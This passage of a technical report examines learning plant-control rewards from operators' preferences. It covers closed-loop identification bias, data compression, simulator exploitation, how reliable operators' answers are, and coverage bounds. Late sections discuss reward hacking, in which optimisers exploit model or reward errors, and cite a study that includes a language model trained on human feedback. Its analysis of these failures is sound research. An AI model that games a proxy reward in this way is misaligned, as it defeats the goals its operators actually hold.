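| Runs based on the current best guess of the reward | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between the top two methods on the coffee task was not statistically significant. Participants rated the chosen questions 6 out of 7 for ease of answering, compared with 4.5 for random runs. This suggests that informative questions do not have to be confusing, at least when each run is a sensible attempt at some goal. But the researchers told participants what to prefer, so the study did not test whether people can work out their own priorities from six questions.

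*PRIMT* (2025) uses language models to write new runs and to edit existing ones. It takes a run that people preferred and changes a few steps to make it worse. Because the two versions are otherwise the same, the reward model can learn which steps mattered. The software assumes the edited version is worse, so on a plant an operator should check that it is.

### In a control room

None of these studies asked plant operators to judge simulated runs. The closest plant example is the purification tower in Japan, where operators accepted or rejected actions recommended by a controller. Software could have learned a reward from those decisions, but the engineers had already trained the controller.

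A digital twin, a plant model continually updated with live data, would be a natural source of runs. It could start from the plant's current state and show an operator two ways to continue. But operators would need more time than the participants in these studies. People took about eight seconds to compare two driving clips, while a plant start-up can last for hours. Reddy and colleagues warn that people may be unable to judge long and complicated behaviour, such as managing public transport.

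Shorter runs are easier to judge but can hide delayed effects. A simulated hour at 190 °C would end before a later shift had to deal with the fouling. An operator who knows about fouling may still reject the run, but one who judges only by the 14 tonnes on the screen will prefer it. The software will then count that answer as evidence for R even if R′ is correct. The engineer should therefore extend the simulation to the next cleaning, which helps only if the plant model includes fouling.

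## What happens when the plant simulator is wrong?

If the simulator is wrong, software may choose a way of running the plant that works only in simulation. Operators can encourage this by preferring simulated runs that have good results but are impossible in the real plant. Errors are likely because logs of steady operation contain little information about how a plant responds to change. Asking operators which of two runs is more realistic might correct some errors, but researchers have tested this only on puzzles and simple control problems, with a program answering in place of a person.

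### Why steady operation makes poor data

In system identification, engineers fit a model to data. Ideally, they move a valve on purpose and record what follows. But most of a plant log is closed-loop data, recorded while a controller was adjusting the valve in response to the readings. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) explains that several standard methods give systematically wrong answers with such data, because the valve's position depends on the disturbances.

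Suppose the invented reactor has a steam valve, and opening it by one percentage point warms the reactor by 2 °C. A simple controller closes the valve by half a point for every degree above the set point. Then the feed changes, which would warm the reactor by 4 °C if the valve didn't move. The controller closes the valve by one point, which removes 2 °C, and the reactor settles 2 °C above the set point. The log records the valve closing by one point and the temperature rising by 2 °C. Every other disturbance produces the same ratio, so a model fitted to this log will predict that opening the valve by one point cools the reactor by 2 °C.

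That prediction is the controller's rule in reverse. *Interactive Closed-Loop System Identification Using ITCLI* (Rivera, 2014) shows that this happens generally when disturbances dominate the data, because the fitted model then tends towards minus the inverse of the controller. Rivera also warns that a wrong model may fit closed-loop data perfectly. The reactor model is an example, since it fits every record exactly but gets the direction of the effect wrong.

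Changing the set point helps. If operators raise it by 4 °C, the controller opens the valve by one point and the reactor warms by 2 °C, which is the correct ratio. (A controller this simple gets only halfway to the new set point.) When a log contains both kinds of change, and they are unrelated, the fitted effect of one point of valve opening is

2 × (S − D) / (S + D),

where S is the variance of the set-point changes and D is the variance of the disturbances. If the two are equal, the valve seems to do nothing. If S is nine times D, the fitted effect is 1.6 °C, still a fifth too low.

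There are better methods, and *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) puts the main ones in a common framework. It shows that most of them differ in how they describe the plant and its disturbances. One approach fits the plant together with a noise model, which describes how disturbances vary over time. In the Linköping exercise, with 10,000 measurements, a model of the right size but without a noise model was very different from the true system. Adding a suitable noise model brought it very close. Another standard method produced a false peak with low estimated uncertainty, so an engineer who trusted the error bars would have thought the peak was real.

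Alternatively, an engineer can fit the response to set-point changes and then derive a model of the plant from that response. Rivera notes that this requires exact knowledge of the controller, which is hard to get if operators often take over by hand. Neural networks face the same problem. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) fits them to set-point changes, which reduces the bias but removes it only for linear systems. The method also assumes that set-point changes are independent of disturbances, but an operator may well change the set point because the feed is dirty.

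Even with the right method, the data may contain too little information. Rivera quotes the control theorist Lennart Ljung, who points out that feedback makes data less informative because its purpose is to suppress disturbances. Engineers could get informative data with the controller running, but only by accepting poor control. Logs from well-run plants are therefore likely to be especially uninformative.

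### Searching years of records

Some stretches of a log are more useful than others. In *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data*, Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues (2015) searched 37 months of records from 195 control loops at a chemical plant. Their software looked for a change in the set point, or in the valve if operators were controlling it by hand. It then checked that the measured output varied, that the data could support a stable estimate, and that past valve movements helped predict the output better than the output's own past alone did.

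The last test matters because an output can change for reasons other than its input. In one stretch of data, a temperature changed considerably while its input hardly moved. The earlier checks accepted this stretch, but the last test rejected it because an outside disturbance had caused the change.

The software marked about 1.45% of the samples as possibly useful. It found every stretch in which engineers were known to have run experiments, and models fitted to those stretches were very similar to the engineers' own. But about 39,100 of the roughly 39,500 stretches it found under automatic control came from flow loops, whose set points changed often. The rest came from temperature, pressure, level and density loops.

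Bittencourt and colleagues ignored periods when a controller was holding a constant set point. In their experience, fitting even a very simple model to such data "very rarely leads to useful models". They wanted data for tuning single controllers, using linear models with one input and one output. A simulator that produces whole episodes for operators to judge also has to predict how control loops affect each other, so the useful share of a log could be even smaller.

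### What the database throws away

The logged readings may not be the original ones, because many plant databases save space by keeping only some readings and later joining them with straight lines. The usual method, swinging-door compression, stores a reading, sets a tolerance above and below it, and checks whether a straight line can still represent the readings that follow. When a line no longer can, it stores the last reading that fitted and starts again.

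*The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses* (Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah, 2004) tested the effects of compression on three flow signals from BP, each with nearly three hours of readings taken every ten seconds. Compression shifted the averages slightly and reduced the variance. Two originally linear signals appeared nonlinear when the software kept one reading in four, which could lead an engineer to choose the wrong kind of model. The signals also became more predictable, because compression removed random variation. This is a particular problem for closed-loop data, since the better methods depend on describing that variation correctly.

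Thornhill and colleagues suggest using compressed data only if the software kept at least one reading in three, and even then with caution. In a data set from the chemical company Celanese Canada, only five of 21 signals met that standard. For the worst signal, the database had kept about one reading in 94, and the rest could not be recovered. Thornhill and colleagues did not fit plant models to compressed data, so it is unclear how large the errors in such models would be.

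An engineer can at least check for compression before fitting anything. Readings filled in between two stored points lie on a straight line, so they appear in the data as a long run of equal changes. Each run meets the next at a stored point, so counting these joins gives an estimate of how many readings the database kept.

This study is old and storage is now cheap, but the practice continues. AVEVA, which sells the widely used PI historian, still describes swinging-door compression in its documentation. A 2019 column in Control Global criticizes plants for keeping a 1% tolerance out of habit. If the reactor's thermometer covers a range of 300 °C, a 1% tolerance is 3 °C, so the 2 °C response to the steam valve could appear in the log as a flat line.

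### Physics-based simulators

Engineers can instead build a simulator from physical laws, such as the conservation of mass and energy. Such a simulator helps most in conditions the log doesn't cover. Suppose the reaction in the invented reactor follows the Arrhenius equation, which relates reaction rate to temperature, with an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole. A straight line fitted to the rates at 170 and 180 °C predicts a 45% faster reaction at 190 °C than at 180 °C, while the Arrhenius equation gives 77%. If the reaction releases heat, the straight-line model will also underestimate how much cooling the reactor needs, and the simulated run will look calmer to an operator than a run on the real plant would.

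However, a physical model covers only what its builders included, and they may have left out fouling. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Control of Complex Chemical Processes*, Park, Shim and Lee add that precise physical models take a lot of time and effort, and that it is still hard to reproduce the varied random behaviour of real plants with them. They also warn that models fitted to past data can be biased, because plants usually run within a narrow range. They propose learning a policy directly from the log, without a plant model. In their tests, the learned policy controlled simulated plants better than a conventional controller whose model came from the same data. But without a plant model, there are no simulated runs for operators to judge.

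Real plants also change over time. Deposits build up in a heat exchanger and reduce heat transfer, so a simulator that was accurate in January may predict too much cooling by June. Engineers then have to re-estimate the heat-transfer coefficient, usually from closed-loop data, which is recorded while a controller is running the process. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) points out that such data may not determine quantities that an ordinary experiment would. Although a physics-based simulator needs less from the log than a fitted one, it still needs some of the same difficult data.

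I would generally trust the physics-based simulator more at 190 °C and the fitted one more within the logged range, provided it passes some basic checks. One such check is to open the steam valve in the simulator and see which way the temperature moves. This would take a minute and would have exposed the mistake in the reactor example.

### How a policy exploits the model

A simulator error does little harm if no policy depends on it. But software that searches for the highest simulated reward tends to find errors that make a policy look better than it is. Researchers call this model exploitation.

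*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as a reversed ranking. A model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) on the real system, but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) in the model,

where J and Ĵ are the total rewards that a policy can expect in each. On the reactor, the simulated 14-tonne hour at 190 °C scores 13.6 under R. Suppose the real reactor would make only 11 tonnes, with 15 off-specification minutes and the same four valve moves. The true score would be 11 − 3 − 0.4 = 7.6, well below the 10.6 of an ordinary good hour. The model ranks the hot policy first, and reality ranks it last.

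The paper proves that, with many policies to choose from, a simulator must reverse the order of at least one pair unless it ranks them all exactly as reality does or rates them all the same. The reversal may not matter, since swapping two nearly identical policies would barely affect the plant. The paper therefore also considers a looser standard that tolerates small reversals, and calculates how far ahead software can safely plan under it. This approach suits short simulated runs better than long start-ups, in which small errors have time to add up.

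For every reversal caused by a wrong model, the paper constructs a wrong reward that would reverse the order of the same two policies on the real system. So if a new policy disappoints, an engineer may not be able to tell from the bad result alone whether to fix the simulator or the reward.

### When operators prefer the impossible

Asking operators which run is better does not correct the simulator. Operators who want R will usually, and reasonably, prefer the simulated hour at 190 °C even though that run is impossible.

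The effect of a wrong simulator depends on the form of the reward. If the reward scores only tonnes, off-specification minutes and valve moves, the learned reward is still good evidence about how operators weigh them. The policy will exploit the simulator's errors, but the learned reward will be correct, and engineers can reuse it once they have fixed the simulator.

If the reward can also depend directly on temperature, the software may add a bonus for running at 190 °C, as if operators valued the temperature itself. That bonus would remain even if engineers later corrected the simulator to predict 11 tonnes and 15 off-specification minutes. Rewards based only on measured results are therefore safer, although they can leave out things that operators care about.

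Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that Sim-OPRL, the method in which operators compare simulated runs, uses their comparisons only to learn the reward and leaves the plant model unchanged. Its penalty for disagreement between plant models does not always help either. Five models fitted to different samples of the steam-valve log would all predict the same wrong effect, so there would be no disagreement to penalize.

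### Asking which run is more realistic

RENEW, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduced in July 2026, corrects the simulator with people's answers to this question. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces the reward of each run with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it:

P(A more realistic than B) = σ(log p(A) − log p(B)).

Suppose a robot in a maze walks into a wall. The model gives a 60% probability to the robot passing through the wall and 20% to it staying where it is. For these two results, the formula simplifies to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), so the model predicts that a person will call staying put more realistic only 25% of the time. If people keep choosing staying put, the software adjusts the model to make it more probable.

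RENEW fits three models and looks for situations in which their predictions disagree. It simulates one step from each of these situations several times, asks which result is most plausible, and retrains the models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes, starting with models fitted to 500 recorded steps each. This table shows the percentage of steps that the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten trials:

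| Maze size | Before questions | After 1,600 untargeted labels | After 1,600 RENEW labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

Each label compares two results. Choosing the best of four results gives three labels, so 1,600 labels require about 530 choices. Targeting the questions helped in every maze, but less in the larger ones.

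On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, training on 100,000 untargeted labels raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043 because the model lost some of what it had learned from real data. RENEW lowered the error to 0.026.

Learning how a system works from comparisons alone is far less efficient than learning from observed steps. In the puzzles, matching a model trained on 1,000 observed steps took about a million comparisons. At one comparison a minute, an operator would need almost 17,000 hours to make that many. On a plant, this approach makes sense only for repairing a model that is already mostly right.

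A program gave all the answers by checking each result against the true one, so the tests do not show how well people would do. The researchers also did not train policies in the corrected models. Better predictions should leave policies less model error to exploit, but the researchers did not measure this.

Plants also differ from mazes in that temperatures and flows vary continuously. Two simulated results may differ by a tenth of a degree, making it hard to say which is more realistic. The researchers tested two simple continuous problems, a car climbing a hill and a swinging two-part arm. With two results per question, RENEW did worse than asking untargeted questions on both problems. With eight, it did better on the arm, but its error was larger than either method's with two.

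Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim to correct only obvious errors, such as objects passing through walls, and say that they are not trying to correct thermodynamics. This excludes many of the errors that matter for a process plant.

### Could operators spot subtler errors?

Experienced operators might notice simulator errors that an untrained person would miss. The nearest evidence comes from transport. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two studies that used expert judgement to make simulations more realistic. In a 2024 study, licensed drivers judged the realism of simulated traffic, and a 2019 study used pilots' preferences to adjust a model of aircraft encounters. But drivers and pilots judge movements they can see, while control-room operators would have to judge numbers and trend graphs.

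The evidence from plants is less encouraging. At Texas City, the crew was filling a tower with its drain valve closed, so the low level reading was physically implausible, but they did not recognise the danger in time. An operator reviewing a simulated run at a desk should do better, because the crew was busy with a start-up and nobody had asked them to look for impossible readings.

Nobody seems to have tested whether process operators can identify errors in a plant model. I expect them to be good at judging the direction and timing of a plant's responses, which they see every day. An operator would immediately reject a run in which opening the steam valve cooled the reactor, and would probably notice a column responding in two minutes instead of twenty. A small excess of product over feed is harder to see, but software can find it by comparing what goes in with what comes out, so there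 is little reason to ask operators to look for it.

However, RENEW might never ask about the steam valve, because its models would predict the same wrong effect. Even if it did, both results might be wrong. If one shows the reactor cooling by 1.9 °C and the other by 2.1 °C, an operator can only choose the less wrong one. A session with operators should therefore let them answer "neither" and explain what would really happen. It should also include a few simple tests of each valve, whether or not the models' predictions differ.

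Operators' sense of what is realistic also comes mostly from the same narrow range of operation as the log. They may reject a run at 190 °C only because they have never seen one, so the engineer should ask why before changing the model to match. An answer like "it never does that" may only mean that nobody has tried, but if the operator says "the cooling water could not remove that much heat," the engineer can check that with a calculation.

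## How reliable are operators' answers?

Operators' answers are probably good enough to learn from when two episodes clearly differ, but software can easily misinterpret them. People seem to judge both how well someone acted and how good the results were, whereas most methods assume that they judge only the results. The evidence below comes mainly from volunteers and crowd workers who judged simulated robots, cars and games, so some of the claims about plants are conjecture.

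### When people replace the program

In most of the tests described so far, a program answered the questions using a reward that the researchers gave it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, simulates the answers to avoid collecting them from people. Control engineers often do the same. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes a method for tuning controllers through comparisons. Coutinho and colleagues tested this method in simulation in 2024.

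To see what difference human answers make, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, hired about 100 crowd workers who had never done research in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers compared recorded clips, and the researchers fitted rewards to their answers and trained policies with three standard offline algorithms. The table gives average scores on nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots, where 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. A transformer is a neural network that can take earlier parts of a clip into account.

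| Training algorithm | Reward network | Program's answers | People's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Plain | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Plain | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Plain | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

People's answers usually worked about as well as the program's. The one large loss became a gain when the researchers changed the network, so it probably came more from the training than from the people. But these datasets are a weak test, because policies can score well on them even with a wrong reward, as *CLARIFY* (2025) warns.

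In simulated driving, policies trained on people's answers succeeded in 71% of runs, compared with 63% for the program's answers and 70% for a reward that the researchers had written and repeatedly adjusted. On the Atari game Breakout, people's answers led to a score of 33.5 and the program's to 3.0. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the program's answers were less useful, even though it had the true reward, because it only added up the reward within each clip, while people took a broader view.

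On a left-turn driving task, workers also agreed with experts more when they were shown five worked examples. Agreement reached 98% when the researchers also discarded labels from workers who did badly on questions that experts had already answered. Some of that agreement therefore comes from removing people who disagreed, and at a plant, an engineer may most need to hear from the operators who disagree.

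Newer studies have found that scores fall modestly on average when people give the answers. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replacing a program's answers with people's lowered the average score on seven datasets from 78.6 to 75.5. The largest drop, from 108.1 to 90.8, was on a two-legged walker. Scores barely changed on the robot-arm tasks, for which four participants gave the answers.

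In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to judge 50 pairs each on two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and opening a door. When a program gave the answers instead, their method beat copying the recorded actions by 13 percentage points on the button task and 17 on the door task. With people's answers, it beat copying by 12 points on both. A common alternative did 4 points better than copying on the door task with a program's answers, but 10 points worse with people's. Results with a program's answers may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a method.

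### Good results or good decisions?

Most methods apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of the rewards in each episode. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the actions fell short of the best available. When chance plays no part, it is

regret = V(start) − (reward earned + V(end)),

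where V is the highest total reward that anyone could still earn from that state.

Suppose two hours remain in a shift on the invented reactor, and an hour that begins with the reactor steady can score at most 10.6. One episode begins in an upset, and that hour can score at most 1.0. A skilled crew makes 6 tonnes, with 20 off-specification minutes and 12 valve moves, which scores 6 − 4 − 1.2 = 0.8, and leaves the reactor steady. The other episode begins with the reactor steady. A careless crew lets the temperature drift and makes 9 tonnes, with 10 off-specification minutes and 4 valve moves, which scores 9 − 2 − 0.4 = 6.6. The next hour can then score at most 7.6.

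| | Skilled recovery | Careless hour |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | 1.0 + 10.6 = 11.6 | 10.6 + 10.6 = 21.2 |
| Reward earned | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| V(end) | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| Regret | 0.2 | 7.0 |

More than 99% of the time, operators will prefer the careless hour if they judge by summed reward and the recovery if they judge by regret.

The recovery hour had less product, more off-specification minutes and more valve moves. If an operator prefers it, software that assumes summed reward can fit the answer only by treating it as a mistake, giving product a negative weight, or giving off-specification minutes or valve moves a positive one. A few such answers among many ordinary ones would merely distort the weights, which is harder to notice than a weight with the wrong sign.

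Knox and colleagues tested both readings on 1,812 answers from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. They had taught them the reward as amounts of money, so they could calculate the sum and the regret exactly. The average prediction error was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means they gave people's actual answers probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward but left most of the variation unexplained. It also led to near-optimal policies more often when there were few answers, though both readings did well with many.

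The way a question is presented can also change how people interpret it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some participants the summed reward of each path and others its regret. Answers moved towards the measure shown, although nobody had told participants to use it. In another experiment, with nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret.

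If an engineer displays the tonnes produced in large type above each episode, operators may therefore judge the episodes by tonnage. Displayed scores can also make people look more reliable in experiments than they would be on a plant, which has no true score to display. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's true score as a guide for close calls. Most still preferred the lower-scoring clip in some comparisons, which the researchers attribute to some high-scoring clips looking clumsy.

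A simple precaution is to compare episodes that begin and end in similar conditions. The V terms then cancel, so both readings give the same answer if chance has little effect. The engineer can still include upsets by pairing each with a similar one.

### How plant records could mislead

Operators may judge a decision by its outcome. Extra cooling was the right decision when the pump vibrated, but it still ended in a shutdown three times in ten, and an operator who sees the shutdown may rate the decision lower. Luck can also make a bad decision look good. Earlier start-ups at Texas City with a high tower level ended without an explosion, so anyone judging by results would have approved of them.

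Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is presented. Plant operators may lean towards outcomes, but this is a conjecture. An engineer could test it by showing some operators the whole episode and others only the part up to just after the decision, then comparing their answers.

Short recorded episodes, like short simulated runs, can end before slow consequences such as fouling appear. Taranovic and colleagues note that a single step gives people too little context, but long episodes are hard to compare reliably. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes that people judge an episode by the reward within it plus the value they expect afterward. If so, two operators with the same aims could give opposite answers because only one of them expects fouling.

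Operators may also answer according to who they think will be in control. In a driving-simulator study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about a self-driving car's abilities changed which drives they preferred. An operator might approve of a fast start-up by an experienced colleague but reject the same one if software were going to repeat it. The engineer should tell operators whether to assume a person or software will be in control.

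Trend plots probably cause errors too, because they leave out information such as a radio call about dirty feed. Operators who worked that shift may remember the call, but others will see only that the crew cut the heat for no visible reason. If the plots never show feed quality, most operators will make the same mistake about the same hours. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that errors tied to features of an episode can be harder to detect than errors spread evenly, so software that looks for odd answers may miss these shared mistakes.

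### Asking better questions

People make more mistakes when two episodes are close in quality. In CLARIFY's tests, they skipped more pairs and answered less accurately as the difference in true reward shrank. This is consistent with the Bradley-Terry formula, but it causes problems for software that selects difficult questions, such as the disagreement method of Shin and colleagues. On four simulated tasks, a scripted teacher that skipped pairs with similar rewards could answer only 13% to 32% of the pairs that method selected, compared with 36% to 50% for a basic method.

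CLARIFY learns from the skipped pairs. It represents each episode as a list of numbers, then moves the two episodes of a skipped pair closer together and those of a clearly answered pair further apart. It then favours new pairs that are about as far apart as the clearly answered ones. The scripted teacher could answer 47% to 76% of the pairs chosen this way.

The researchers also had people answer 100 questions about a simulated walker in each of three runs. With CLARIFY's pairs, 87% of the answers matched the true reward and the policy scored 421. With pairs chosen by disagreement, 67% matched and the policy scored 266. But choosing only the clearest pairs cut success at turning a dial from 78% to 61%, probably because the pairs were too much alike. *SENIOR* (2025) similarly looks for pairs with visibly different movements, so that people can compare them easily.

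Operators should be able to answer "can't tell", because a forced choice may mean nothing. Knox and colleagues left "can't tell" answers out of their analysis, but these answers can also be useful. In CLARIFY's tests with a scripted teacher, adding the step that learns from skipped pairs raised success from 71% to 78% on the dial task and from 62% to 68% at sweeping an object into a hole.

Ranking episodes orders more pairs per answer than comparing separate pairs. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person compares each new episode with the middle one in a ranked list, then with the middle one in the remaining half, and so on until its position is clear. Ranking 20 one-hour episodes this way takes at most 69 answers and orders all 190 pairs. With 500 scripted answers, using ranked lists instead of separate pairs raised the success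 rate from 11% to 52% at closing a box and from 70% to 96% at pulling a lever, but made little difference on the dial task.

The disadvantage is that this covers fewer hours than 69 separate pairs, which could have covered 138. A wrong answer can also misplace an hour relative to many others, although the researchers report that the method still worked with noisy answers and with people.

Software can also estimate how consistent each operator is, using

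P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(R(A) − R(B))),

where β is that operator's consistency. If A leads by 1.5, an operator with a β of 1 will prefer it 82% of the time, and one with a β of 0.2 only 57% of the time. The software can then give the second operator's answers less weight. (It has to fix one operator's β, because doubling every β and halving the reward would change nothing.) It is a conjecture that this would help on a plant, and Yuan and colleagues' filter is only a cruder relative of it. It would not correct a shared bias either. Someone who always prefers the hour with fewer valve moves, whatever else happened, is perfectly consistent.

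### Whose wishes count?

Taranovic and colleagues trained each policy on one person's answers, and the results varied no more between people than between repeated runs in which a program gave the answers. But those people all had the same instructions, while shift crews, engineers and managers may want different things.

Suppose the day shift uses the strict weighting from before, counting each off-specification minute as a loss of 0.2 tonnes, and the night shift uses the lenient one, 0.05 tonnes. The day shift will then prefer the earlier example's 10-tonne hour to its 12-tonne hour 82% of the time, and the night shift 32%. If both shifts give equally many answers, 57% of all answers will favor the 10-tonne hour, and the software will infer a weight of about 0.12 tonnes, which neither shift uses.

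The same 57% could come from operators who all hold that middle weight, or who have no real view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which is about people who rate language models' answers, argues that researchers should check whether people have stable preferences before combining them. They can do this by repeating questions. If the two shifts differ, an operator who sees the same pair again will repeat the first answer about 63% of the time, compared with 51% if everyone holds the middle weight. This assumes that operators do not remember their first answer.

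*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) presents a method for learning representative rewards from users whose preferences differ. The tests used scripted users, with 16% or 28% of their answers altered to imitate mistakes, so they do not show how well the method would distinguish between real shifts of operators.

No method can decide whose reward the plant should use. Pooling the answers hides that decision, because a shift that gives 300 answers will outweigh one that gives 100. Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether 190 °C fouls the vessel, and measurements should settle those, whatever most people believe. Others are about priorities. A manager who answers for the plant's output has a fair claim to decide how heavily the reward penalizes off-specification product, but operators know more about the strain of constant valve moves and are the ones in danger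 when a start-up goes wrong. It seems best to fit a separate reward for each group, find the recorded hours that the groups rank most differently, and have the people responsible meet to discuss them.

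## How much accuracy is lost when the learned policy departs from logged behaviour?

If the learned policy runs the plant much as the operators did, the learned reward and plant model should be about as accurate as they were on the log. Their errors matter more as the policy spends more time in conditions rarely seen in the log. In conditions missing from the log, only assumptions about the plant and the reward can limit the loss. Researchers have proved formulas for these losses and tested some on small puzzles and simulated robots, but not on plants.

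### Two errors in one disappointing hour

A policy can do worse than expected because the plant model predicted the wrong result or because the learned reward gave the result the wrong score. Let Ĵ be a policy's expected total in the plant model and J its expected total on the real plant. If r̂ is the learned reward and r the true one, the disappointment is

Ĵ(π, r̂) − J(π, r) = [Ĵ(π, r̂) − J(π, r̂)] + [J(π, r̂) − J(π, r)].

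The first bracket is the model's error, and the second is the reward's.

The earlier hour at 190 °C scores 13.6 under R in the plant model but only 7.6 on the real reactor. If R′ is the correct reward, the true score is 2.6. Errors in the model then account for 6 points of the 11-point overestimate, and errors in the reward account for the other 5. An ordinary good hour scores 10.6, so the engineer expected to gain 3 points but lost 8.

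### Measuring coverage

Coverage describes how well the log represents what a policy would do. The ratio C in the limit on OPRIDE's policy compared visits to states, and the usual measure counts actions too:

C(π) = max d_π(s, a) / d_log(s, a).

Here d_π(s, a) is the share of time the policy spends taking action a in state s, d_log(s, a) is the same share in the log, and the maximum is over all states and actions. Theorists call C the concentrability coefficient. A value of 1 means the policy behaves exactly as the log does.

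In the reactor's log, 2% of hours lie between 180 and 185 °C and the other 98% lie between 170 and 180 °C. If a learned policy has 60% of its hours in the upper band and 40% in the lower, the ratios are 30 and 0.41. C is therefore 30, provided that the policy's hours and the log's are distributed the same way within each band. If 30% of the policy's hours were between 184 and 185 °C, compared with 0.1% of the log's, C would be at least 300.

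C counts actions, so it is infinite for a policy that raises the heat at 184 °C if operators never raised it at that temperature. A plant with thousands of sensors almost never returns to exactly the same state, so an engineer has to group similar states before counting, and C depends on the grouping.

C limits how much an average error can grow. Let e(s, a) be the error in the learned reward. Then

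average of e² under the policy = Σ d_π e² = Σ (d_π / d_log) d_log e² ≤ C × average of e² in the log.

The root-mean-square error can therefore grow by at most a factor of √C. Suppose the learned reward is correct below 180 °C but 0.71 too high in the hotter band. Its root-mean-square error is √0.02 × 0.71 = 0.10 on the log and √0.6 × 0.71 = 0.55 under the policy. The error grows by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, the most the formula allows. An engineer who tested the reward on held-out hours from the same log would measure an error of only 0.10.

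For any policy that goes above 185 °C, C is infinite, and the formula sets no limit on the error.

A log cannot realistically cover every policy, since that would include running the reactor at 250 °C. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang, 2025) distinguishes this requirement from a much weaker one, that the log cover a single policy, usually the best one. The weaker requirement can be enough if the software is suitably cautious about everything else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 proof that if C is finite for the best policy, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to C. If C is 30, learning needs about 30 times as much data as for a policy that the log matches. If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the logged policy.

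That result assumes a limited number of distinct states and a log that records the true rewards. A plant log meets neither condition, so an engineer who also has to learn the reward will probably need more data.

### Low error on the log, large loss on the plant

A learned reward can have a small average error on the log and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose operators took the reactor to 190 °C in one hour out of 10,000, or about once in 14 months, and the learned reward is correct except that it omits the 5-point fouling penalty at that temperature. Its root-mean-square error on the log is 5 × √0.0001 = 0.05. If a policy kept the reactor at 190 °C, the error would be 5 in every hour. With even fewer such hours in the log, the measured error would be lower, but the policy would be no better.

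Software that maximises the reward will tend to seek out such hours, just as it exploits errors in a plant model. In their work on OPRIDE, Yang and colleagues consider rewards learned from comparisons especially vulnerable to this, because each comparison records only which episode was better.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies this problem using the correlation between an approximate reward and the true one. It calls an approximate reward a reasonable stand-in if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions of a familiar "base" policy. It defines reward hacking as maximising the stand-in and getting a lower true reward than the base policy earned. A learned reward that predicts well on data like its training data should pass this correlation test, so passing the test is weak evidence that the reward is safe to maximise.

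In the reactor example, a learned reward can correlate almost perfectly with the true reward on logged data and still favour a worse policy. Suppose hours in the 180 to 185 °C band are truly 0.2 points worse than other hours, but the learned reward overrates them by 0.71 points, so they appear 0.51 points better. If true scores in the log have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between learned and true rewards over the log is 0.995. A policy that spends 60% of its hours in the band would appear to gain 0.30 points an hour over the logged policy but would actually lose 0.12.

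Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on human feedback. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars helped regulate the flow of human drivers. The stand-in reward was average speed, while the true goal was a short total commute. The two were correlated under ordinary driving, but once the software maximised speed, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of the base policy.

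Glucose control is the closest of these to running a plant, because it also involves keeping a measured quantity in range. But in all four cases the software could train by trial and error in the same simulator or system it was later judged on, so there was no error in the model of the system. In a plant, there would be error in that model as well as in the reward.

They also measure distance from the base policy by the average ratio, whereas C is the largest ratio. For the reactor policy, the average over its own hours is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0.41 = 18.2. Subtracting 1 gives the χ² divergence, a standard statistical measure. The average reward error under the policy is then at most √18.2 × 0.10 = 0.43, which is almost exactly this policy's actual error of 0.6 × 0.71 = 0.43. The average is much smaller than the maximum when a policy visits a rare state only briefly, but it is still infinite if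 the policy visits a state that the log never reached.

### A guarantee for recorded comparisons

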